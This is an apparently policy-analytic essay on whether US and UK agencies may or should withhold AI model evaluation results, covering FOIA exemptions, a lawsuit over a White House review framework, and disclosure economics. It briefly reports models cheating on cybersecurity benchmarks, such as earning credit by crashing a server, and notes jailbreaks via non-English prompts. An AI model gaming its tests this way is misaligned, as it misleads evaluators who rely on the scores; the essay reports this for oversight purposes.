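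Exemption 1 covers information properly classified under an executive order. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, requires an authorized official to decide that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official can describe. It forbids classifying information to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. Judges rarely overrule officials' judgments about damage to national security.

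A record of how a model broke into a simulated power company could plausibly meet this standard. A statement that the model did worse than its predecessor would be harder to classify on its own, although officials may classify a collection of individually harmless facts. The government starts with a strong case for withholding results from the classified benchmarking process created in June 2026. Exemption 1 does not cover the center's unclassified evaluations unless someone classifies them.

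**Material that another statute protects.** Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold information that another law protects. The *Statutory Appendix* from the *Argus Leader* case reprints the text, which requires that law to either leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding or refer to particular types of matters. A 1959 law of this kind protects information about the National Security Agency's activities. A hacking result therefore has a protection in the NSA's files that it would lack in the center's. The transfer of sensitive testing to security agencies in 2026 changed what the public can obtain, even where classification rules stayed the same.

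Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person," which includes a company. The courts have twice changed the meaning of "confidential" in ways that favor AI developers.

Under a 1974 decision, an agency that wanted to withhold a company's information generally had to show that disclosure would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., relaxed this test for voluntary submissions. The case concerned nuclear plant safety reports that an industry body had given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not share them without the body's consent. The court held that information a company provides voluntarily is confidential if the company would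 not customarily release it to the public. It kept the stricter test for information that companies had to submit.

That case closely resembles AI testing, since it also involved safety information that an industry provided voluntarily and in which the public had an obvious interest. The court reasoned that the government would lose access to such reports if it couldn't keep them private.

The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), rejecting the requirement of substantial competitive harm. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each store received through the federal food stamp program. The court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

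*Argus Leader* narrowed the legal gap between voluntary and compulsory submissions by applying the same definition of "confidential" to both, but a practical gap remains. A law that compels a company to submit safety data can also require the agency to publish it, which leaves the company with no assurance of privacy. A developer that voluntarily provides a model for testing can demand that assurance as a condition, so voluntary testing readily meets the Supreme Court's test.

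In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that to withhold a company's confidential information, the agency must still show that disclosure would foreseeably harm the company's commercial interests. A company also can't treat information it has already published as private, so a developer that describes a government test in its system card weakens any later claim that the test's existence is confidential.

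Where Exemption 4 applies, officials have little freedom to publish the information, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

**The agency's own findings** are a weaker candidate for Exemption 4, because the agency did not obtain them from the company. Bloomberg News sued the Federal Reserve for the names of banks that had received emergency loans, and in 2010 the appeals court in New York ruled that the Federal Reserve had not "obtained" the loan details from the borrowers, because they came from its own decisions to lend. A federal judge in Washington reached a similar result in 1999 for a government audit, because it contained the auditors' analysis and didn't just restate what the audited organization had supplied.

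The same reasoning should cover most test scores. In 2024, the US center attacked Sonnet's safeguards and its own staff graded the answers, while Anthropic supplied only the model. But an agency can't publish a company's secrets by copying them into its own report. In *Gulf & Western v. United States* (1979), the court in Washington let the government withhold the parts of an agency document that contained information from a contractor.

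A developer could argue that a score should be treated like the information in *Gulf & Western* because it reveals something about a secret product, even though the government produced the score. This argument is fairly strong before release, particularly if a rival could infer from the score how the developer trained the model. It loses most of its force once any customer can run the same test, but keeps some for versions with the safeguards removed, which customers never receive. How a court would rule on an AI model remains uncertain.

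**Internal deliberation.** Exemption 5 protects communications within the government that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The privilege most relevant to testing protects the advice and opinions officials exchange before a decision, to let them speak frankly. It doesn't normally cover facts that an agency can separate from the advice, or a policy the agency has adopted.

A table of scores should be easier to obtain than a memo on whether those scores justify delaying a release. In *US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court let two agencies withhold draft opinions on wildlife, even though these contained the agencies' last views on a proposal that another agency then changed. If officials stopped an unfinished evaluation in June 2026, the government could cite this decision to withhold the draft, although it might still have to release any facts that can be separated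 from the rest.

A document can lose its Exemption 5 protection when an agency sends it outside the government. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that letters between a department and Indian tribes were not internal, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. A developer receiving test results also has its own interests, so the version the center sends to the developer is harder to withhold than the notes the center's staff write for each other.

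An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if the fact of its existence is exempt from disclosure, so even a formal request may not reveal whether a test took place.

### How UK law differs

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to the UK institute through its parent department, which normally has 20 working days to reply to a request. A dissatisfied requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal.

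British law differs from US law mainly in its public-interest test. Many British exemptions are "qualified", which means the department may withhold the information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, it must disclose. US law has no such test for classified records, company secrets or internal advice, so a requester can't win by showing that the public badly needs the information.

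| Subject | United States | United Kingdom | Public-interest test in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Exemption 1, for properly classified information | Section 24, where secrecy is required to safeguard national security | Yes |
| Security agencies | Exemption 3, through laws such as the NSA's | Section 23, for information from or about listed bodies | No |
| Information given in confidence | Exemption 4 | Section 41, where disclosure would be a breach a court could punish | Not separately, but the public interest can be a defense |
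| Commercial harm | Exemption 4 | Section 43 | Yes |
| Policy advice | Exemption 5 | Sections 35 and 36 | Yes, in most cases |

Section 23 is the broadest barrier to disclosure. It covers any information that GCHQ supplied or that relates to it, however harmless. The National Cyber Security Centre, which works closely with the institute, is part of GCHQ, so a hacking test result they produced together might be withheld without any weighing of the public interest. Britain's defense science laboratory is not a listed body, so a result on biological weapons would more often fall under section 24, which requires the department to weigh the public interest.

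Another exemption, section 22A, covers ongoing research that is meant to lead to a published report, if early disclosure would harm the research or the people involved. It is also subject to the public-interest test. The institute could use it to withhold findings during a study, but the justification weakens if no report ever appears.

The balance can shift over time, as it might for DERWENT, the code-named model in the institute's December 2026 monitoring report. If the developer has not yet released the model, the institute could probably lawfully refuse a request for its real name by citing commercial harm. The same argument could fail a few months later, once the model was on sale.

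As in the United States, the exemption for information received from others does not clearly cover the institute's own measurements. It may not cover the testing agreements either. In a 2006 case about Derry City Council's contract with the airline Ryanair, the Information Tribunal held that the terms both sides had negotiated were not information the council had "obtained" from the airline. Someone requesting the agreements could rely on that ruling, though the department might still claim that disclosure would harm commercial interests or relations with the United States.

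### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The clearest test of these rules so far is a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, to obtain the White House framework for reviewing models before release. Officials completed the framework around 1 August 2026.

Some of the contents have leaked. *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues, 2026), the nonprofit's main legal brief, summarizes what people briefed on White House meetings told Axios. The framework reportedly applies only to closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the 30-day review, during which the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log every use.

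On 3 August, an unnamed official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but added, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House went through the framework with selected companies the next day.

On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science and technology office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part or invited to take part, and the legal authority for the framework. The nonprofit made similar requests about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July.

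The nonprofit also asked for faster handling. The cyber office replied that it would need more than the usual 20 days because of limited resources. The science office told the nonprofit to resubmit its request another way, and the other two hadn't acknowledged their requests within the ten days allowed for deciding whether to expedite them.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order a complete response by the end of the month, arguing that developers release new models every few weeks and the records would soon be out of date. It requested the rules, the participants and the criteria for granting access, but not test results, so even a complete victory would not release any scores. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that the group isn't seeking classified information and that the "classified benchmarks and coverage thresholds" are outside its requests.

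A group of organizations also pressed for publication, writing to President Trump on 9 September that the framework "must be public" (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Semafor reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology was the letter's other leading signatory.

The science office produced the first records within two weeks of the lawsuit, but it had blacked out nearly everything of substance in the 132 pages. Marcus learned little from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

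Later in the case, the two sides agreed to narrow the requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a joint report to the court on 15 September limited them to four categories: the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE that officials had given to AI companies, the identities of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal authority for both programs. An agency that agrees to search for and produce records does not usually give up its right to claim exemptions, although The Information described the government's later refusal as coming "despite" a September agreement.

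The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, which Protect Democracy posted with an index of the withheld records. The cyber office, replying for all four defendants, said it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages. It withheld every page and said no part could reasonably be separated and released.

| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
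| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The claim for withholding the draft order looks the strongest. The record is a draft and includes a discussion of legal powers with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, so two familiar privileges probably apply. But it is also the only record the government cited for the legal basis of the two programs, so if the court accepts the claim, the public will still not know that basis.

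The claims over the framework itself are more open to challenge. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been mistaken, the document may contain a classified section, or someone may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 allows classification even after a FOIA request, if a senior official oversees the decision for each document. A court would probably not treat an unnamed official's remark as a binding admission.

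The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government. A policy that officials wrote for companies doesn't obviously fit either category.

Exemption 5 is also hard to apply, since officials had finished the framework and shown it to outsiders. The government's best argument is probably the privilege for presidential communications, which can protect final documents as well as drafts. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely, and ordered its release. Protect Democracy could argue that the case for releasing a framework AI companies already have is even stronger.

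The dispute over the trusted partners' names is closer. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the cyber office, and such lists are a standard example of confidential business information. Protect Democracy can answer that it wants to know whom the government approved, which was the government's own decision, like the Federal Reserve's decisions to lend. But if the government approved all but a few of a company's customers, releasing the approved names would reveal most of the original list.

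The index shows that officials were sending companies the names of trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework. It lists no record described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, although the nonprofit had specifically requested them.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear even who had access to it. No ruling on the exemptions appears to have been reported by early December. A judge could read the 60 pages in private before deciding, and could order the release of only some of them.

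Anyone who wants the test results would have to bring a different case. Protect Democracy did not sue NIST, where the US center keeps its evaluations, or the NSA, whose director decides which models the framework covers. A request to NIST for the center's unclassified scores on an American model already on sale would face the fewest obstacles. The government could not rely on Exemption 1 unless it had classified the scores, and it would have to explain why numbers its own staff produced belonged to the developer.

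## Which reasons for secrecy hold, and for which parts of a result?

US and UK law allow agencies to withhold many test results but seldom require them to withhold their own unclassified findings. Officials who withhold those findings are therefore usually choosing to, and they need reasons.

Neither government appears to have set out its reasons for secrecy in one place. The White House has not publicly explained the reported June 2026 instruction to the US center. Forlini (2026) wrote in August, in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that it was unclear whether officials were keeping the framework private for national security, to avoid comments from outside experts, or for some other reason. Readers have to piece together the full case for secrecy from British policy papers, the June executive order and officials' remarks.

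### The case for withholding

The most serious worry is that findings could guide an attacker. In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that evaluators hold "sensitive information on how AI systems can be misused" and on how to remove their safeguards. A full record of a hacking test would show which prompts and tools made the model perform best, where it got stuck, and how a person helped it. An attacker with that record could skip weeks of trial and error.

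A rival state might learn something from the scores alone, such as which American model is most worth stealing. Some tests also draw on intelligence about real attackers, so publishing them could reveal what officials know or fear. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that only governments can run national security evaluations, "as they require access to very sensitive knowledge". According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the White House has similarly argued that parts of its own reviews need to stay secret and that some tests could contain classified information.

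Publishing a test's questions can also spoil the test. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published question may end up in the next model's training data along with its answer. A high score would then reflect what the model had memorized. The AI Safety Institute had a related worry about manipulation when it decided to keep its methods confidential.

Another reason for secrecy is to protect developers' interests. The White House order promises "confidentiality" and "intellectual-property protection" to companies that share a covered frontier model. Competitors could infer from an unreleased model's scores how far ahead its developer is and roughly when to expect a launch. The UK institute has treated even the names as sensitive, using one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-release exercise.

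Developers also take part voluntarily, and one that expects bad headlines may not volunteer again. Secrecy may therefore preserve tests that can lead developers to fix flaws, even if the public doesn't see the results. This is perhaps the best argument for secrecy, because it applies to every part of a result.

Finally, an early result may not accurately describe the finished product. The institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available sooner and are similar to the one the developer will release. A proxy's score could make the finished model look more or less dangerous than it is.

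### Six parts of a result

These reasons don't apply equally to everything an agency might publish. The table splits a result into six parts and shows when each reason could justify withholding each part. "Test items" means the questions, the simulated targets and the prompts used to attack safeguards.

| Part of the result | Helps attackers or rivals | Spoils the test | Exposes trade secrets | Deters developers | Misleads about an unfinished model |
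|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact and date of the test | No | No | Until the model is announced | Until the model is announced | No |
| Version tested and access given | Rarely | No | Only details of internal systems | Only details of internal systems | No, it helps readers interpret the score |
| Headline finding | Until release or a fix, and longer for some biology | No | Until release | Possibly | Until release |
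| Comparison with other models | Until release, and longer for some biology | No | Until release | Possibly | Until release |
| Scores on each task | For the most dangerous tasks | Only if they reveal the tasks | Until release | Possibly | Until release |
| Test items | Yes, if they are dangerous | Yes, while in use | Rarely | Rarely | No |

### Attackers and rival states

Security is a strong reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a much weaker reason to withhold the finding that it succeeded. Even some critics of secrecy accept the first point. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) agrees that evaluations should not release information that could help someone launch a cyberattack. He wants "specific, targeted restrictions" on that information instead of secrecy about the whole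 process.

The two governments have shown that they can report test results without revealing the attack methods. Their reports of late 2024 gave the success rates of attacks on Sonnet's safeguards without the attacks themselves, and in July 2026 they described how far Kimi K3 got through a simulated break-in.

The case of Kimi K3 is hard to reconcile with the view that headline results on hacking are too dangerous to publish. Its developer was about to release the weights, after which nobody could withdraw the model. If publishing a hacking result is ever too dangerous, it should be for a model like that. Yet since 2025 the US center has devoted its model reports to open-weight Chinese models and none to closed American ones, whose developers could still repair or withdraw them.

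Anyone can test an open-weight model, so attackers learn little from a government report that they couldn't find out for themselves. They can't test a closed model before its release, which is a reason to keep its results secret until then. Once the model is on sale, that reason weakens because attackers can try it too. They still can't test the version with its safeguards off, which is a reason to withhold the details of that test for longer.

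The security argument for secrecy applies most broadly in biology. Someone who wants help with a dangerous virus might not need the government's methods if the government has named the model that helps most and refuses least. Companies can patch their computers after a worrying result on hacking, but nobody can protect a population from a new virus that quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* omits its work in this field, and the institute publishes its biology findings mostly as pooled figures. Withholding a model's name seems reasonable when its safeguards are known to be weak, but is harder to defend when they have held up well.

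Security may also not be the real reason for withholding a particular result. At a conference on machine learning and information security, teams attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, to try out a NIST framework for managing AI risks. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Llama, for instance, would give information about joining terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian or Gujarati. It made sense to keep the exact prompts private until the companies could respond, but the total of 139 would not help an attacker. The Decoder attributed the nondisclosure to politics.

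### Who checks the science

Secrecy can make the tests worse. The policy researcher Janet Egan argued in June 2026 that hiding evaluations leaves fewer people to check the science.

The US center's work gives some support to this. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described the center's search for cheating in the logs of its past evaluations. On the public Cybench challenges, at least 0.3% of the logs showed a model succeeding because it had found answers or walkthroughs online. On CVE-Bench, an internal test, at least 4.8% of the logs showed a model succeeding by cheating. Models were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw, but some got credit for just crashing the server.

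The rate was 16 times as high on the internal test because the scoring had a loophole, not because the test was private. But outsiders couldn't have spotted the loophole, because they couldn't see the test. The center's staff found it themselves, which shows that a closed organization can correct its own mistakes. But they found it in evaluations they had already run, and somebody may have relied on those scores in the meantime.

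Government specialists with security clearances can do some of this checking, as NSA experts did when they read transcripts of the o1 tests. But these specialists are few, and they work for the same government that ran the test. Outsiders may also ask questions that nobody in the government thought of.

### Keeping the questions secret

The worry that publication could spoil a test is well founded, but it justifies keeping only the test items secret, so evaluators can still publish the scores. The UK and US bodies belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its July 2026 guidance, *Best Practice*, says evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping a benchmark's questions or answers private.

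The US center, CAISI, already works this way. For its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used PortBench, a software engineering test it had built and kept private. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software engineering test, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%, a gap of 7 points. On PortBench they scored 44% and 78%, a gap of 34 points.

DeepSeek's model may have memorized the public test, or PortBench may just be harder for weaker models. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, fell from 73% to 41%, slightly further than DeepSeek's model. In either case, the center gave readers useful information from a private test without revealing any questions.

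NIST made the same division in a testing program it announced in July 2026. It keeps the test data sealed so that nobody can train on it, and gives participants common metrics and scoring.

Test questions are more likely to leak through the developer than through the public. When testers send questions to a model running on a developer's servers, the developer may be able to record them, and withholding scores from the public doesn't prevent this. The AI Security Institute has therefore asked for guarantees that developers won't log its tests.

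A similar problem affects the threshold for a covered frontier model, which is classified (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). A developer that knew the threshold could try to keep a model just below it. But officials may share the assessments with developers, and the White House planned to give the details of its framework only to participating companies (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). The risk of manipulation would be an odd justification for this secrecy, because the companies best placed to manipulate the process know the most about it.

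Testers can keep test items secret for as long as they use them. When they retire a set, they could publish the harmless items so that others can check the old scores, but instructions for building a weapon would stay secret permanently.

### Trade secrets and unfinished models

Both these reasons become much weaker on release day, because by then rivals can buy access to the model and its developer has usually published a long list of scores to advertise it.

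The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guide *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) advised developers to publish the methods and results of their evaluations from before and after release, in as much detail as they could give "without introducing risks to public safety". The advice covered only companies' own information, so it didn't commit the institute to anything. Still, the institute evidently didn't think companies should keep pre-release results secret forever by default.

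Some information stays sensitive after release, such as the safeguard prototypes that OpenAI showed the UK institute. An agency can leave such details out and still say that testers had them. Developers may also be able to hand over less. The US center has worked with a group called OpenMined on ways to evaluate models without exposing private data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. OpenMined's software lets researchers analyze data they can't see or copy.

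When testers evaluate an unfinished model, the best way to keep its score from misleading readers is to say which version they tested. The o1 report did this, so readers could allow for the early version's trouble with software tools. The risk of a misleading score is a reason to wait for the model's release before publishing, but it is also a reason to publish more about the test. Testers could repeat a few tasks on the released model and publish both scores.

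In August 2026, American officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early versions (Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026)). The closer the tested model is to the product, the less an agency can cite the difference between them as a reason to withhold results.

### Would companies stop cooperating?

No developer appears to have said publicly that it would withdraw from testing if agencies published the results. This isn't conclusive, and companies' actions are better evidence, because a company that said so would look bad and could easily warn officials in private instead.

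OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the testers after the critical reports of 2024. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI called for strengthening the US center only a week before the story about the pause in the center's reports. OpenAI also included the UK institute's unflattering findings on GPT-6 Astra in its own system card.

The most worrying case is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK institute Mythos 5.1, which came soon after the institute disclosed what Mythos 5 did in its tests. But the White House had asked for first access, which is enough to explain the decision, and the institute later received Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic had been reacting to the bad publicity, it would probably have withheld access for longer.

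American developers also have a strong reason to cooperate that is unrelated to publicity. In June 2026, Forlini recounts, the government effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models returned. Developers that saw this happen are unlikely to refuse a test because of a critical blog post. The UK institute publishes more about developers than the US center does, even though it should have more to fear from offending them, since the British government hasn't used any comparable power.

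Publishing results could still discourage developers from cooperating. A developer might tolerate one bad report but not five, and a smaller company might be more easily put off. Agencies can reduce that risk by showing the developer a draft, correcting factual errors and printing its reply. The risk doesn't justify letting the developer decide whether the report is published.

### What software flaws can teach

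Computer security researchers have for decades had to weigh warning the public against helping attackers. They usually do this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately, sets a deadline, and publishes once a fix is ready. If the deadline passes without a fix, the researcher normally publishes anyway, which gives the maker a reason to hurry.

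Under a policy from 2021, Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they fix it in time, the team waits another 30 days before releasing the technical details, so that users can install the update. In July 2025 the team also began a trial in which it keeps the flaw itself secret but announces, about a week after reporting it, which product is affected, when it told the maker and when the deadline expires.

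This works well for many weaknesses in an AI product. The two flaws that the US center found in ChatGPT Agent were handled in much the same way. They were reported privately, fixed quickly and described publicly. Closed models have an advantage over ordinary software because the developer can protect every customer at once by changing its own servers. In its 2025 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute counted weak safeguards as "model flaws" and advised developers to publish a policy on how people should report them.

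The comparison is less exact for jailbreaks. A developer may block one prompt and leave a dozen close variants working, so it isn't always clear when a flaw is fixed. A set deadline is useful because it doesn't depend on the developer saying the flaw is fixed.

The comparison with software flaws mostly fails for a model's abilities. If testers find that a model can break into company networks, there is no faulty line of code to replace. The developer can try to train the ability out of the model, but defenders need the same skill to find weaknesses before attackers do. It can also add safeguards, but attackers may get around them. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't make anyone install the safer version.

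When nobody can patch the model, the repair has to happen in the networks and programs it could attack. The White House order provides for some of this by setting up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches, and by letting selected partners use a covered frontier model early to strengthen their defenses. A short delay in publishing can therefore still be useful, because it gives defenders a head start.

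But that work will never be finished, because some hospital computers will always be unpatched. If officials wait until every possible target is safe, they will never publish. The model's release is a better limit on secrecy, because from then on attackers can discover its abilities by using it, and defenders who don't know about them are at a disadvantage.

The deadline is also harder to enforce. A researcher who finds a flaw in software already on sale can publish without the maker's permission, but a government tester with an unreleased model depends on the developer for access and may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Enforcement becomes easier after release, when the agency can test the public version like anyone else.

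### How long each part can stay secret

Before release, the reasons for secrecy together justify withholding almost everything from the public, including that the test took place if the developer hasn't announced the model. An exception would be a danger so serious that officials want to argue publicly against the release.

The agencies should normally publish the headline finding and the comparison with other models immediately after release or within a few weeks, as they did for Sonnet, o1 and GPT-6 Astra. The UK institute says its staff save time by writing and reviewing a draft of the report, including the kinds of claims they expect to make, before they receive the model.

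A government tester can withhold the details of a safeguard's weakness until the developer fixes it or a deadline passes. The 90-day deadline common for software may be too long for AI models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and its successor on 9 November, so a report delayed for 90 days would have reached customers after the next model did. A 30-day deadline would suit this pace better, with more time for flaws that are both dangerous and hard to fix.

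Longer secrecy is justified for test items still in use, working attack methods, information from intelligence sources and some biology findings on named models. Even then, the agency can say that it is withholding something and give the general reason. The UK institute gave no such reason when it withheld its biology findings in 2024.

Once a model is on sale, none of the stated reasons for secrecy justifies withholding the fact that it was tested, the date of the test or the version tested. These details don't help an attacker, reveal test questions or show how the developer trained the model. NIST disclosed that the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations. It could also publish the names and test dates of the models that customers can already use, with a note that a test is not an approval.

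## What can a reader infer when no result is published?

When a new AI model goes on sale and no government finding about it appears, what a reader can infer depends on who holds the result, what they want the public to believe and whether they are free to publish. The absence could be a bad sign if someone would have publicized good news, or a good sign if officials would have warned people about anything serious.

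### The unravelling argument

The case for treating silence as bad news comes from two economics papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Both papers describe a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. The seller may stay silent but can't successfully lie.

In a hypothetical market, many developers each have a checkable safety score for their model. Scores run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and all four are equally common. If a developer doesn't publish its score, customers assume it equals the average score of all the developers that didn't publish.

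If models scored 1, 2, 3 or 4 in equal numbers and every developer stayed silent, customers would rate every model at the average, 2.5. Developers with a 4 would publish to get a higher rating. The remaining scores would average 2, so developers with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and developers with a 2 would publish. Only developers with a 1 would stay silent, and customers could work out their score from that silence. If this process, called unravelling, worked reliably for AI tests, a law requiring publication would be unnecessary.

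The argument requires that the information exists, that customers know it exists, and that they can check it once the seller discloses it. Disclosure must be free, and customers must be suspicious enough to assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. The seller must also want customers to think well of the product, a condition that is easy to overlook because it is so obviously true of sellers.

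*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that this process can stop early if publishing does a developer even modest harm. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 0.75 rating points. Developers rated 4 or 3 still gain by publishing. Those rated 2 would gain only half a point over the 1.5 average for silent developers, so they stay silent, as do those rated 1. Customers then know that a silent developer has a low rating, but not whether it is a 1 or a 2.

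### When there may be nothing to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the assumption that the seller always has the information. A silent seller might then be hiding a bad result or might have no result, and customers can't tell which.

In the example, suppose only half of the developers have a score, and customers don't know which half. Developers with a 3 or a 4 publish, while those with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and customers can't tell them apart from developers that have no score. Two-thirds of the silent developers have no score, and the average for the silent group is about 2.17. If customers rate every silent developer at that average, a developer with a 1 gets more than twice its actual score, and a developer with a 2 also does slightly better by staying silent.

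The protection shrinks as tests become more common. If 90% of developers have a score, customers rate silence at about 1.46, so developers with a score of 2 now prefer to publish. *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) proves the general result that a seller discloses more as the probability that it has information rises.

When agencies don't confirm which models they tested, a developer with a poor result can pass as one whose model was never tested. NIST's total of more than 40 evaluations didn't prevent this, because readers couldn't connect any of the results to a product. A list of tested models would prevent it, even if the list contained no findings.

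### Why a government agency is different

An agency doesn't meet most of the conditions for unravelling, starting with motive. Customers can guess what a silent seller is hiding because they know it wants to look good. The US center and the UK institute don't sell the models they test. Their officials might prefer to publish alarming findings, to warn people or justify a bigger budget. They might also prefer reassuring findings, to keep developers cooperative or promote their country's industry. If they favor alarming findings, silence suggests the results were reassuring, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts for a seller.

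The agency may also have no choice about publishing. If an order forbids staff to publish anything about a class of models, good and bad results alike go unpublished, so readers can't infer anything about a result from its absence. If an agreement instead lets the developer veto publication, silence would be some evidence of a bad result, because developers would presumably veto bad results more often than good ones.

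The other conditions fail less completely. Readers can't check a score for an unreleased model, though they may trust the agency that reports it. Publishing takes staff time and may reveal something useful to an attacker. Readers also often don't know whether there was a test, which adds Dye's ambiguity to these problems.

The developer fits the theory better than the agency does, because it usually receives the findings and wants customers to think well of its model. If outsiders knew that a developer had favorable government findings and was free to publish them, its failure to do so would be mildly suspicious. But confidentiality terms may prevent it from publishing. It may also have favorable results from its own tests and see little to gain from adding the government's.

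### The inference in numbers

A reader can calculate how much to infer from an unpublished result. Suppose the reader knows that a test took place, and the test had a 10% chance of producing a serious finding. Call every other result clean. The 10% and the publication rates below are only illustrative.

Let *p* be the chance of a serious finding before the reader learns whether the agency has published anything. Let *a* be the share of serious findings the agency publishes, and *b* the share of clean ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an unpublished finding is serious is:

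*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

The numerator counts serious findings that stay secret, and the denominator counts all findings that stay secret. The table applies the formula to 1,000 tests, of which 100 produce serious findings and 900 produce clean ones.

| Agency's policy | Serious findings kept secret | Clean findings kept secret | Chance that a secret finding is serious |
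|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket silence: publishes nothing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Warning policy: publishes 80% of serious findings and 20% of clean ones | 20 | 720 | About 2.7% |
| Good-news policy: publishes 20% of serious findings and 80% of clean ones | 80 | 180 | About 31% |

The same silence should therefore make a reader much less worried under the warning policy, three times as worried under the good-news policy, and just as worried as before under blanket silence. The effect depends on which results the agency withholds, not how many. An agency that published half of its serious findings and half of its clean ones would also leave the reader's estimate at 10% whenever it was silent.

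Now suppose the reader thinks the warning policy and the good-news policy are equally likely. The chance that a secret finding is serious is then 10%, since 100 of the 1,000 secret findings across both policies are serious. This is lower than the simple average of 2.7% and 31%, which is about 17%, because 74% of findings stay secret under the warning policy and only 26% do under the good-news policy. Silence is therefore evidence that the agency follows the warning policy, so the reader should give the 2.7% more weight.

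Readers who don't know the publication policy therefore can't draw a conclusion from silence. The estimate returns to exactly 10% because the two policies are assumed to be mirror images and equally likely. A reader with some reason to think one policy is more likely should shift their estimate slightly toward what silence would imply under that policy.

A reader can infer even less from silence when it is unclear whether a test took place. If there is a 50% chance that the agency tested the model, silence under the warning policy lowers the chance of a serious problem to about 6.9% instead of 2.7%. Under the good-news policy, silence raises it to about 14% instead of 31%.

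By the same formula, silence can be only a weak sign of bad results when an agency rarely publishes. The US center had published reports on at most about one in six of its evaluations by May 2026. Even if it had published only clean results and hidden every serious one, a 10% chance of a serious finding would rise only to 12% for an evaluation without a report, because most clean evaluations would also have no report. Silence could still be strongly reassuring if the center reliably published serious findings, but there is no evidence that it does so for American models.

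### Finding the starting point

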